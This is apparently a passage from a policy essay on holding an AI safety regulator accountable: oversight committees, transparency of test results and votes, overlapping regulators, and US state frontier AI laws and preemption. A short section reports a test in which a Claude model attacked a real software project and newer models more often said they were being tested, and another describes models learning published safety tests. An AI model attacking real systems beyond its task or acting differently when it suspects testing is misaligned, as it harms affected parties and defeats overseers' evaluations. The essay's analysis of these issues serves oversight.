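Blame is easier to assign if one body makes all the decisions. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a policy that outsiders can't tell who was responsible. The water industry, as Cromwell describes it, fits this well because an economic regulator, an environmental regulator and a government department were all involved. In 2025 the British government decided to replace the economic regulator, Ofwat, with a single regulator for water. The public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, also recommended a single regulator for construction, after finding that responsibility had been badly fragmented.

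Even in a single AI safety regulator, several people could contribute to the same failure. A tester might miss a danger, a manager might shorten the test and the head might sign the approval. Punishing only the head is simple but can be unfair, and punishing the organisation may not affect anyone who made the mistake. Bovens considers it morally better to judge officials by what each one contributed. That requires a record of who advised what, and officials who expect personal blame may become too cautious.

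A single regulator can more easily excuse poor results because there is no second agency to compare it with. Suppose it misses six dangerous abilities in a year. It may be incompetent, or that year's models may have been unusually hard to test. If a second regulator had tested the same models and missed only two, the difficulty of the models would be a poor excuse. Results from foreign regulators can partly substitute for those of a second agency, as long as the foreign regulators test the same versions of the models.

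A single regulator is also harder to punish. A legislature with two regulators can move work from the worse one to the better one, but if it closes or severely underfunds its only AI regulator, the public loses its protection. The regulator's managers know this, so a threat to close the agency is not credible. Smaller penalties are more credible, such as freezing senior managers' pay or requiring a second opinion on approvals until the regulator corrects a fault. In the United States, where Congress can remove an agency's head only by impeachment, it would be sensible to write such penalties into the law that creates the regulator.

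### The House of Lords inquiry

In February 2024, the Lords committee reported that parliamentary scrutiny of Britain's roughly 90 regulators was mostly a reaction to bad news. The Institute for Government, a think tank that counts 116 statutory regulators, told the committee that no parliamentary committee had called 36 of them to give evidence between 2020 and 2023. The Lords committee had examined seven regulators in three years. At that pace, it would need almost 39 years to examine 90.

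The committee proposed an Office for Regulatory Performance to review regulators routinely. Like the National Audit Office, it would report to Parliament, get its funding from Parliament's budget, and publish its findings. It would judge how well regulators met their objectives, whereas the audit office focuses on value for money. Lord Hollick, who chaired the inquiry, wanted a yearly report card on each regulator. He contrasted Westminster with the European Parliament, which has a large permanent staff to prepare its questioning of European regulators.

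Some witnesses doubted that another body would help. Meg Hillier, who chaired the Commons Public Accounts Committee, worried that other parts of the system might stop seeing it as their job to examine regulators. Charles Randell, a former chair of the financial conduct regulator, compared the idea to adding another turtle to an already enormous pile. Bishop of the Institute for Government wrote in *House of Lords report provides clear direction for regulatory reform* that the report's diagnosis was accurate but some of its proposals were underdeveloped.

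Randell's objection is weaker for an AI safety regulator, which would be new and have no pile yet. The more serious difficulty is that an office covering 90 regulators would probably have few people who could judge a model evaluation. The report describes a more promising precedent from 2011 and 2013, when the Commons Treasury Committee placed its own specialist advisers inside the Financial Services Authority. The advisers could see the relevant papers, question staff and examine drafts of the authority's reports on two failed banks. A committee could send a few engineers with security clearance into an AI regulator in the same way, and could do so every year without waiting for a failure.

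The Conservative government answered the committee's proposals on 16 May 2024, according to the UK Government's *Government responses to proposals in House of Lords Industry and Regulators Committee* (2024). It proposed reforms that needed no legislation, including a public register of regulators. Labour won the election in July and reconsidered the whole subject. In the Lords debate that September, the technology minister Baroness Jones said that Labour's planned Regulatory Innovation Office would not be the independent body the committee wanted. According to Hansard, the office's main purpose would be to help innovative businesses deal with regulation.

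The government has since concentrated on economic growth. In evidence published by UK Parliament, the minister Blair McDougall described a joint team from the business department and the Treasury that checks whether regulators are "delivering the right outcomes". This makes regulators more answerable to ministers but does little to make them answerable to Parliament. The Committee of Public Accounts (2026) complained that the Treasury's definition of growth was too vague to measure success. It also found that departments' own chief economists, rather than an independent body, would check the savings the government claimed from cutting regulation. According to Local Government Lawyer, a Lords report of May 2026 found it unclear whether the government wanted regulators to let the public bear more risk. An AI safety regulator given equally unclear aims could not know what its overseers would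 later criticise.

### Too many overseers

Adding forums does not always increase accountability, because each forum asks for different information and judges it by different standards. Bovens calls this the "problem of many eyes". Suppose one committee accepts the values used earlier, H = 100 and D = 5, and wants the regulator to refuse any model with more than a 4.8 per cent chance of being dangerous. Another sets D at 20 and would accept a chance of up to 16.7 per cent. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, one committee will object whatever the regulator decides. The regulator can also excuse almost any decision by citing the committee that agrees with it.

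The US Department of Homeland Security is the best-known example of divided oversight. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks reported that the department's leaders appeared before at least 88 committees and subcommittees of Congress, and recommended that each chamber have a single main committee to oversee the department. The number later rose above 100. Joshua Clinton, David Lewis and Jennifer Selin (2014) surveyed senior federal officials and found that those in agencies overseen by more committees reported less influence from Congress relative to the White House. The survey measured officials' perceptions, and agencies with many overseers differ in other ways too, but the result suggests that divided oversight can weaken a legislature's influence over agencies.

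### The Senate dispute over an AI committee

In the autumn of 2026, American senators argued about whether AI needed its own committee. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) reported an early proposal from Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico in September. The issue became more prominent after the Democrats won the midterm elections and Chris Van Hollen challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate leadership. In a letter to both candidates on 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026), a Democratic senator from Colorado, suggested a select committee that would work alongside the existing committees and have enough power and resources to help the Senate keep pace with AI.

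Van Hollen preferred a joint committee of both chambers. He would combine it with stronger oversight by existing committees and a law requiring independent evaluation of leading AI companies, according to Giella (2026) in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle*. Committee leaders who would lose jurisdiction were less enthusiastic. According to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*, Ron Wyden, who will chair the Finance Committee, wanted to see the details first. Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Commerce Committee, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense". Lau and colleagues relay a report that incoming House committee leaders were lobbying against a similar panel to protect their jurisdictions. Schumer won on 1 December and has not said whether he supports a committee.

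Cruz had an obvious interest in keeping his committee's jurisdiction, but his argument had some merit because AI affects banking, defence and health, which specialised committees understand better. Whether to create the new committee should depend on its powers. If it could only hold hearings, it would add one more overseer. If it could also write the regulator's governing law and approve its senior officials, and the other committees gave up those powers, the regulator would answer mainly to one committee.

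In 1946 Congress created a single committee, the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, to oversee the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed". The committee had exclusive authority over nuclear legislation, and its members became experts. They also became some of nuclear power's strongest supporters, and critics blamed them for tolerating weak safety regulation. Congress abolished the committee in 1977 and divided its work among other committees. A single AI committee could grow equally close to its regulator, or to the industry. Limiting members' terms and leaving the regulator's budget to the appropriations committees would reduce that risk.

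The committee would also need to meet in public. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) criticise the nine private forums on AI that Schumer organised in 2023, for which the Senate released no comprehensive record. They partly blame the secrecy for the failure of later AI bills. That is hard to prove, since Schumer blames Republicans for leaving the negotiations. But voters cannot judge how well senators question a regulator if they do it in private. Some evidence about dangerous models has to stay secret, and a committee could hear it in a closed session after questioning the regulator in public about everything else.

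## Transparency

Transparency is the availability of information about a regulator's rules, reasons, contacts and results. It does not by itself make the regulator accountable, but legislators can only question a regulator about what they can find out. Most of the remedies proposed so far, from petitions to outside audits, also work only if someone outside the regulator can see what it did.

### What a regulator could disclose

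An AI safety regulator would hold six main kinds of information.

| Information | Who could use it | What harm disclosure could do |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and reasons | Developers planning a model, courts, legislators | Little, unless the reasons reveal a trade secret or a weakness in a model |
| Contacts with industry | Journalists, rival companies, public-interest groups | Companies may stop raising problems early |
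| Internal votes and dissents | Legislators, courts, official critics | Officials may hide their doubts |
| Test results | Researchers, customers, insurers, foreign regulators | Attackers learn what a model can do, and developers learn how to pass the test |
| Incident data | Other developers, security staff, researchers | Attackers may copy the incident, and companies may report less |
| Enforcement | Investors, customers, legislators | An early accusation can hurt an innocent company or warn a guilty one |

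A regulator can publish a rule much more safely than the details of the test that enforces it. From 2009 Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the official emissions test and cleaned the exhaust fully only while the test ran. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An AI developer could gain an unfair advantage on a test without intending to, because published test questions spread to web pages used to train models.

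A regulator can detect whether a model has merely learned its safety test by publishing only some of the test requests. Suppose it writes 1,000 dangerous requests, publishes 200 and keeps the rest secret. If a model refuses 98 per cent of the published requests but only 80 per cent of the secret ones, it has probably learned to refuse the published requests without becoming as safe on others.

The regulator should keep a register of its contacts with industry that records who met whom and what they discussed. In many of its proceedings, the US Federal Communications Commission requires people who argue a case to its officials to file a summary, usually within two business days. Britain's statutory register of lobbyists is much weaker. It covers only consultants who lobby ministers and the most senior civil servants for clients, so a developer that sent its own staff would not appear in it.

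A register of contacts with the regulator provides some of the evidence needed to show that a company has captured it, because it records what the company did before a policy changed. Each entry should include any wording the company proposed, so that readers can compare it with the final rule, though a close match may only mean that the company was right. The register should also cover ministers and campaign groups, because they may press the regulator just as hard.

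Publishing calls immediately could discourage a developer from reporting a dangerous fault. The regulator could log such calls at once and publish them after the developer has fixed the fault.

### Why revealing votes can make experts conform

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that publishing how each official voted can make their judgement worse. He distinguished information about what an expert did from information about how the decision turned out.

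His main example can be restated for AI. Suppose half of all models are dangerous, half of all evaluators are skilled, and evaluators don't know whether they are skilled. An unskilled evaluator's tests raise an alarm half the time, whether or not the model is dangerous. A skilled evaluator's tests always raise an alarm when the model is dangerous, and half the time when it is safe. Each evaluator recommends approval or refusal and wants a reputation for skill.

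If the public learns only whether the recommendation was right, evaluators do best by following their test results. Their recommendations are then right for three-quarters of the dangerous models and half of the safe ones, or five-eighths of all models.

Now suppose the public also sees the recommendation. If evaluators followed their tests, the public would draw these conclusions:

| Recommendation | Chance the evaluator is skilled, if the model proves dangerous | Chance the evaluator is skilled, if the model proves safe |
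|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Approve | 0 | 1/2 |

Recommending refusal is never worse for an evaluator's reputation than recommending approval, and may be much better, so even an evaluator whose tests found no danger would recommend refusal. All evaluators then make the same recommendation whatever their tests show. That recommendation is right only half the time, and the public no longer learns which evaluators are skilled.

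This happens because one answer is much better evidence of skill than the other. If skilled evaluators raised false alarms about no more than a quarter of safe models, evaluators would still report honestly. Publishing recommendations would then help the public identify good evaluators.

In Prat's model, only the fear of a visible failure deters experts from conforming. Revealing an expert's decision is therefore riskier when the public is unlikely to see the outcome, as with most approvals of AI models. He notes that Sweden, despite its strong freedom of information law, withholds information about a public decision until the government has implemented it. An AI safety regulator could similarly hold back individual votes until planted test cases or later experience had shown who was right.

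*Costly transparency*, by Fox and Van Weelden, shows that revealing outcomes can also do harm when one error is much worse than the other. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, and H = 100 and D = 5 as before, approving it has an expected loss of 10 and refusing it has an expected loss of 4.5, so the regulator should refuse. But approval will prove correct nine times out of ten, so an official has a reason to approve if the public only counts correct decisions. Published records should therefore weight each error by the harm it does.

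### The Federal Reserve transcripts

The best evidence on these effects comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its staff had taped meetings since the 1970s to help write the minutes, and most members believed that no full record survived. In October 1993, when the committee was under pressure from Congress, members learned that the staff had kept typed transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts, and later the new ones, after a five-year delay. Alan Greenspan, its chairman, had feared that publicity would reduce debate to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

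In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017) used this surprise to measure how publicity changes discussion. They studied how the 19 members in office at the time spoke in meetings from 1989 to 1997, counting words, questions and numbers and using software to identify the topics each member discussed. The economy also changed during those years, so they compared newcomers with veterans at the same meetings. Publicity should affect newcomers more because they have more of a reputation to build.

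The table shows how much newcomers' behaviour changed relative to that of colleagues with 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the average before the change. Members prepare for the economic discussion, while the policy discussion is more spontaneous.

| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | No clear change | −34% |
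| Questions asked | No clear change | −52% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics in the economic discussion, which suggests they prepared more thoroughly. In the policy discussion they covered fewer topics, and their estimated chance of not dissenting from Greenspan's proposal rose by 3.5 per cent relative to veterans. Publicity thus seems to have made newcomers work harder and conform more.

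To find out which effect was larger, Hansen and colleagues measured how well each member's topics predicted what others discussed later. Newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent, depending on the measure. The researchers concluded that better preparation outweighed the loss of candour.

That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Colleagues may take up a newcomer's topics without making better decisions. When the researchers repeated their analysis with an imaginary change in October 1990, the rise in the use of numbers in the economic discussion was similar in size, though not statistically significant. The evidence that newcomers spoke less in the policy discussion does not have this problem.

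The contrast between the two discussions suggests a practical rule for AI. Evaluators could write their assessments before they meet. The regulator could publish the assessments without names soon after the decision and withhold the record of the discussion for several years.

### The FDA's refusal letters

When the FDA cannot approve a drug in its current form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" that lists the deficiencies. It used to keep these letters confidential unless it later approved the drug, which left companies to explain why their own drugs had been refused. In 2015, FDA researchers compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*, a column by the head of an advocacy group, reports that the press releases gave only 93 of the FDA's 687 reasons for refusal. An FDA task force had proposed publishing the letters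 in 2010, but industry objected and the agency did not act. Scott Gottlieb, who later led the FDA, said the obstacle in his time was the need for staff to remove confidential passages.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 letters and announced a policy of "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) pointed out that most were already public because they concerned drugs the agency had since approved. A more important release followed in September, when the FDA posted 89 letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish new ones promptly. According to *Radical Transparency, Act II* (Wicks and Butler, 2025), the public had never before had access to such letters.

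At least one company became more open. BioSpace's *FDA's CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability* reports that Disc published the FDA's refusal letter when it announced the refusal in February 2026. Repeating the 2015 comparison would show whether other companies have also become more open.

In April 2026 an unnamed drug company petitioned the FDA to stop publishing drug rejection letters. BioSpace's *FDA freezes CRL trove as ‘radical transparency’ push hits speedbump* reports that the petitioner wanted companies to have notice of each release and ten days to contest it. The petitioner also complained that one letter had given competitors a "roadmap" to approval, according to BioSpace's *FDA’s radical transparency policy for rejections runs into legal uncertainty*. The FDA stopped publishing letters that month but confirmed this only in July, in a statement quoted in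 Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release of new drug rejection letters*. Days later it posted 14 more, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters after 3-month pause*.

In October the FDA restated its commitment in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026). But on 12 November, Liu's *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026) reported an apparent second pause.

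The legal basis for publishing the letters is also uncertain. FDA's *Complete Response Letters* cites freedom of information law and the agency's own disclosure rules. But Elizabeth Jungman, a former FDA chief of staff, told a conference that publishing some of the letters is "just not legal", because the agency's regulations treat even the existence of an application as confidential. The FDA has asked Congress for explicit authority, and RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads* reports that the agency also planned to propose new regulations.

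Marty Makary, the FDA head who introduced its policy of publishing refusal letters, left in May 2026. An AI law could make such a policy less dependent on one official by requiring the regulator to publish its refusals, setting a deadline and listing what it may withhold. The regulator would also need money for redaction, which would be harder than at the FDA because a full account of why a model is dangerous could help someone misuse it.

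### The UK institute's account of its own incident

A regulator may be more reluctant to disclose its own failures than a company's. The UK AI Security Institute faced this problem after a test in July 2026 in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 model attacked a real software project. In October the institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which named the model, described what it had done and said that no harm had resulted.

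The institute also replayed the scenario and reported that telling the model the target was real did not make it attack less often. Newer Claude models attacked less, but more often said they were being tested. This makes their better behaviour harder to interpret and is a reason to keep some test scenarios secret. Anthropic published its own account the same month, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, which states that the test ran with internet access on and cyber safeguards off.

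The disclosure was useful because other testers can learn from the model's conduct and the test's design. But the analysis appeared about three months after the test, and both accounts came from organisations involved in the incident. A law could require an AI safety regulator to notify a legislative committee and anyone affected within 72 hours, and to publish a short notice once it was safe to do so. An independent body could then investigate. The United States investigates air accidents this way, through the National Transportation Safety Board, which has been separate from the department that contains the aviation regulator since 1975.

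### Tiered disclosure for one evaluation

Suppose a regulator tests whether a model can break into computer networks. The model completes 12 of 50 tasks, and the limit is 15. The testers also find a way around its safeguards, which the developer fixes before release. The regulator then approves the model by three votes to one. It could divide the information as follows:

| Audience | What it receives | When |
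|---|---|---|
| The public | The version tested, the limit and the score, the decision and its reasons, the estimated chance of danger, an unsigned summary of the dissent, and the register of contacts | On the day of the decision |
| Outside experts with security clearance | Full results and methods, retired test tasks, and supervised access to the model | Within 30 days |
| A cleared legislative committee | The experts' report, the full dissent, and a general description of the safeguard failure and its repair | Within 60 days |
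| Nobody beyond the agency | The regulator's copy of the model's weights, exact instructions for defeating the safeguards, test tasks still in use, and whistleblowers' names | For as long as disclosure would be dangerous |

The developer is an exception, because it needs the instructions to fix the fault. The committee can judge without them whether the regulator checked the repair properly. Publishing the score does little harm here, since anyone could try similar tasks once the model was on sale. If the regulator had refused the model, a precise score might encourage theft, so the regulator could state in the public version only that the model had exceeded the limit.

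The regulator and the developer may both want to exaggerate the need for secrecy, the regulator to hide a mistake and the developer to hide a weakness from customers. An independent reviewer should therefore be able to read everything on the regulator's premises and order the regulator to release more, subject to appeal. Britain's Information Commissioner already has similar powers over most public bodies.

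The reviewer could check a random sample of redactions rather than every one. If a tenth of all redactions were unjustified, a sample of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The regulator could also give the developer ten days to object, as the drug company's petition proposed, while publishing the undisputed parts on time. A developer that objected would have to identify the specific harm, because a general claim of commercial confidentiality could cover almost any unfavourable result.

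Each secret also needs a review date. The regulator could release test tasks when it retires them, and how each member voted once the outcome is reasonably clear. Instructions for defeating safeguards may have to stay secret much longer, because copies of an old model can remain in use after the developer has fixed the weakness in newer versions.

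## One regulator or several with overlapping powers

Disclosure helps outsiders find a regulator's mistakes after it has made them. A second regulator with power over the same firm might catch mistakes earlier. The firm has to satisfy both regulators and cannot choose between them.

### Landau's case for duplication

The political scientist Martin Landau gave the classic defence of overlap in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He was responding to administrative reformers who considered it wasteful to give two agencies the same task. Landau argued that engineers duplicate parts deliberately, because a system can be more reliable than any of its components. If a car has two independent brake circuits and each fails one time in ten, both fail only one time in a hundred. He saw the US Constitution, with its two legislative chambers, separate courts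 and state governments, as a similar design.

Suppose two AI safety regulators each miss 20 per cent of dangerous models. If their errors are independent, only 4 per cent of dangerous models get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But the errors may not be independent, since both regulators may rely on data from the same developer. If half of each regulator's misses come from such a shared cause, that cause alone lets 10 per cent of dangerous models past both. Each regulator also misses a ninth of the other 90 per cent for independent reasons, so a further 1.1 per cent get past both (0.9 × 1/9 × 1/9), for a total of about 11 per cent. A third regulator with the same weakness would lower the total only to about 10 per cent.

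Separate teams can make the same mistakes even without sharing data. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had programmers at two universities independently write 27 versions of one program, then ran every version on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. AI evaluators with similar training and tools could also make the same mistakes as each other.

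A second regulator also adds wrongful refusals. If either regulator can block a model, and each wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe models with independent errors, together they block 19 per cent of safe models (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). The table compares several arrangements, using the earlier values of H = 100 for a wrongful approval and D = 5 for a wrongful refusal. It assumes that 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous. In the last row, a review panel settles disagreements between the regulators and is right 90 per cent of the time.

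| Arrangement | Dangerous models approved | Safe models blocked | Loss per 1,000 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| One regulator | 20% | 10% | 1,475 |
| Two, either may block, independent errors | 4% | 19% | 1,103 |
| Two, either may block, half of misses shared | 11% | 19% | 1,458 |
| Two, both must agree to block, independent errors | 36% | 1% | 1,848 |
| Two, a panel settles disagreements, independent errors | 7.2% | 2.8% | 493 |

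If both regulators miss the same dangerous models, adding the second brings almost no benefit, even before counting its salaries. Even an independent second regulator can do net harm if few models are dangerous. If only 20 models in 1,000 were dangerous, the loss would be 890 with one regulator and 1,011 with two independent regulators that each had a veto. The panel does best because it looks again at models on which the regulators disagree, but it would have to review nearly one model in five.

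### Why divided information can hinder collusion

In *Separation of Regulators Against Collusive Behavior*, Jean-Jacques Laffont and David Martimort (1999) study regulators who may hide what they know in exchange for favours from the firm. Dividing the work between two regulators makes corrupt deals harder to strike if each learns only part of the truth, because each then has less information to withhold and neither knows exactly how much its silence is worth.

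In the earlier example, silence was worth $500 million to a developer, and a lone regulator needed a reward of a tenth of that, $50 million, to resist. If an honest second regulator independently finds 80 per cent of dangers, the first one's silence helps the developer only when the second misses the danger. That silence is then worth $100 million, and a reward of $10 million is enough. A reward that large is still unrealistic, but restrictions on later jobs would need to reduce it by much less.

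This protection depends on keeping the regulators separate. A developer could still win over both if the regulators' staff hoped for jobs at the same few companies, or if one minister controlled both budgets. But regulators that never share information will miss dangers they could find together. They could get most of the benefits of both separation and sharing if each recorded its own conclusions before they exchanged evidence. If the regulators are honest anyway, dividing them prevents no collusion and only makes coordination harder.

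### How separate approvals multiply tolls

Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1993), in *Corruption*, explain how overlap can make corruption worse. Their example is post-Soviet Russia, where a foreign investor might have to bribe ministries, local officials and the central bank, any of which could stop the project. Each official set a bribe without caring how much business the others lost as a result.

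Suppose that at a total toll of $T million per application, developers submit 100 − T applications a year. One official who controlled every approval and wanted to collect as much money as possible would charge $50 million and receive 50 applications. Two officials who each controlled a necessary approval would each charge about $33 million, which would raise the total toll to $67 million and reduce applications to 33. Together they would collect $2.2 billion, compared with $2.5 billion for the single official. With four officials, the total toll would reach $80 million and applications would fall to 20.

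Honest regulators can create the same problem with tests and paperwork. Each may think an extra month of testing is reasonable without counting the months that others have already added. The danger comes from separate vetoes, so it largely disappears if the second body can inspect a model and publish a warning but cannot delay or block its release.

### When each regulator waits for the other

Officials might work less hard when another agency has the same job, whereas adding a second brake circuit to a car, Landau's example, does not weaken the first. *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (Michael Ting, 2003) models agencies that choose their own effort and have their own policy aims. Each may rely on the other to do the work, so two agencies can achieve less than one.

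For example, suppose careful testing catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and routine testing catches 50 per cent. Catching all of them is worth 100 to each regulator, whichever one catches them, and careful testing costs a regulator 20 more than routine testing. A lone regulator tests carefully because the gain of 30 exceeds the extra cost. If a second regulator is already doing routine tests, careful testing by the first raises their joint success only from 75 to 90 per cent, a gain of 15, which is less than the extra cost. Both therefore choose routine tests and together catch 75 per cent of dangerous models, when a lone regulator would have caught 80 per cent.

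Ting found that duplication helps a legislature most when the agencies' aims differ from its own. It helps less when even one agency shares roughly the legislature's aims, because that agency may work less hard once another is doing the same job. A legislature that trusts its AI safety regulator therefore has less reason to create another. If it does create another, it should judge each regulator by its own record, for example by giving both the same planted test cases, so that neither can use the other's work to cover its own failures.

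### State and federal bank supervisors

The best evidence on overlapping regulators comes from American banking. A bank with a state charter has a state supervisor and a federal one, either the FDIC or the Federal Reserve. At many of these banks, the two take turns examining the bank on a timetable it does not control. Both use the same scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest, to rate factors including capital, loan quality and management.

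Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi (2014) used this rotation in *Inconsistent Regulators*. They compared the ratings each bank received from its two supervisors, so lasting differences between banks cannot explain the results. Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. State supervisors then partly undid the downgrades by raising ratings more often.

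Under federal supervisors, the banks also reported worse loans, held more capital relative to their risks and earned lower returns on their assets. Some of this may reflect more honest accounting, since a strict examiner can make a bank admit that a loan has gone bad.

Leniency appears to have done harm. In states where the gap between the two supervisors was larger, more banks failed and fewer repaid the government assistance they had received during the financial crisis. This evidence is weaker than the comparison of ratings, because states differ in many other ways, including how badly the crisis hit them.

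Agarwal and colleagues found that the gap arose mainly because state supervisors gave more weight to local economic conditions, and partly because of differences in resources. They found no support for the claim that state supervisors were lenient because they hoped for jobs at banks. A state supervisor in a recession may reasonably worry that a downgraded bank will stop lending to local firms, so not every lenient rating was a mistake.

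The study gives reasons both for and against giving AI regulators overlapping powers. A second supervisor exposed leniency that nobody could have measured at a bank with only one. But the two supervisors also worked against each other, and banks had to adjust to a different standard with each examination. Federal regulators are not always stricter than state ones. California has an economic interest in its AI companies, much as states have in their banks, yet it passed a frontier safety law when the federal government had none.

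### Three state laws on frontier AI

Three states have adopted broadly similar laws for developers whose models take more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Illinois legislature passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (Future of Privacy Forum) listed it in June as awaiting the governor's signature, while *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) treated it in July as a law that had yet to take effect.

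All three require large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. The main differences are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
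| Filings on who owns the developer | No | Yes | Yes |

These laws overlap, but they provide little of the redundancy Landau had in mind, because the states would mostly read documents from the same developers. If a developer's tests missed a danger, all three states would probably receive the same false reassurance. The Illinois audit comes closest to an independent check, although the developer pays the auditor.

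The states also have limited capacity. Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, points out that the Illinois law gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for the audits. He says that in California the AI company xAI complies by publishing a brief, general safety plan, and that the state has no realistic way to demand more. New York's financial services department can write some rules, but Bullock doubts that it could regulate Californian software companies as precisely as the US Commerce Department could.

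None of the laws makes a developer wait for a state's approval before releasing a model, so they do not add vetoes. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's deadline too. Costs would rise faster if states demanded different tests or contradictory safeguards. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group. He said that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it.

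The chief economist of CCIA, a tech trade group, estimated that overriding state AI laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Most of that would be extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the estimate rests on the group's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, of which 131 passed in 2025 alone, so it does not show how much three laws on frontier models cost.

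### Attempts to override the states

Preemption, in which national law displaces state law, would give a federal AI safety regulator a monopoly. If its rules were weak, no state could impose stricter ones. Congress would also be unable to judge the regulator's performance by comparing it with that of the states.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed broad ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The Trump administration then tried to restrain the states by executive order. The order, issued in December 2025, set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. Six Democratic senators responded with a bill to block the order, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

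The White House also put pressure on a state directly in February 2026, when it told Utah's Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate. Federal politicians can thus reduce the number of regulators without preempting state law, at least in states where their party governs.

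In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's AI Act. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado had already replaced its law with a weaker one in May, before any court ruled on challenges from xAI and the Justice Department.

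### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

The most important proposal in Congress has gone through three versions. The Great American AI Act, the draft Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026, would have overridden for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that Trahan's office described the three frontier laws as "federalized", though the draft did not distinguish this from preemption.

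Bullock argued that the clause would reach much further than those laws. Courts often consider what a state law does in practice as well as what it regulates by name. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a Californian restriction on meat sales because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only federal law could do. A state rule on how companies offer chatbots to children might also be struck down if developers could comply only by changing how they train their models. Bullock also worried that the clause would stop states from passing laws to respond to new dangers in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

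The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, has a narrower clause. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office, Section 9 would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas related to catastrophic risk: transparency, independent auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still apply general laws, regulate those who deploy or use AI, protect minors and set conditions for their own purchases. The summary states that the clause is aimed at the California, New York and Illinois laws, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive.

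The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let states help enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general who opted in could receive developers' reports and sue for fines or a court order. This would give the public some protection if the federal government ignored violations. But states could not raise a federal standard that was too low, and a pending federal lawsuit would block or suspend a state's suit over the same violation. An administration friendly to a developer could therefore sue first and settle cheaply.

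The timing of preemption could also create a gap in enforcement. Large developers would have at least a year after the bill became law to publish their safety plans, and the government would have 180 days to set up an incident reporting system. If states lost their powers immediately, neither level of government would enforce those duties in the meantime. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which supports the bill, has asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready, according to *What They're Saying* from Lori Trahan's office.

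On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that replaced the July clause with "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum that overrides weaker state rules and leaves more protective ones in force. The full revised text had not appeared by the end of November. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might proceed without him. The July bill remains the formal version and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the new members take their seats in January 2027.

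### Who wants one rulebook

The White House, Obernolte and most technology companies favour a single national standard. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) lists two technology trade groups among the supporters of the June draft. Companies have a legitimate reason to prefer uniform rules, since they train a model once and sell it in every state. They would also have only one regulator to lobby.

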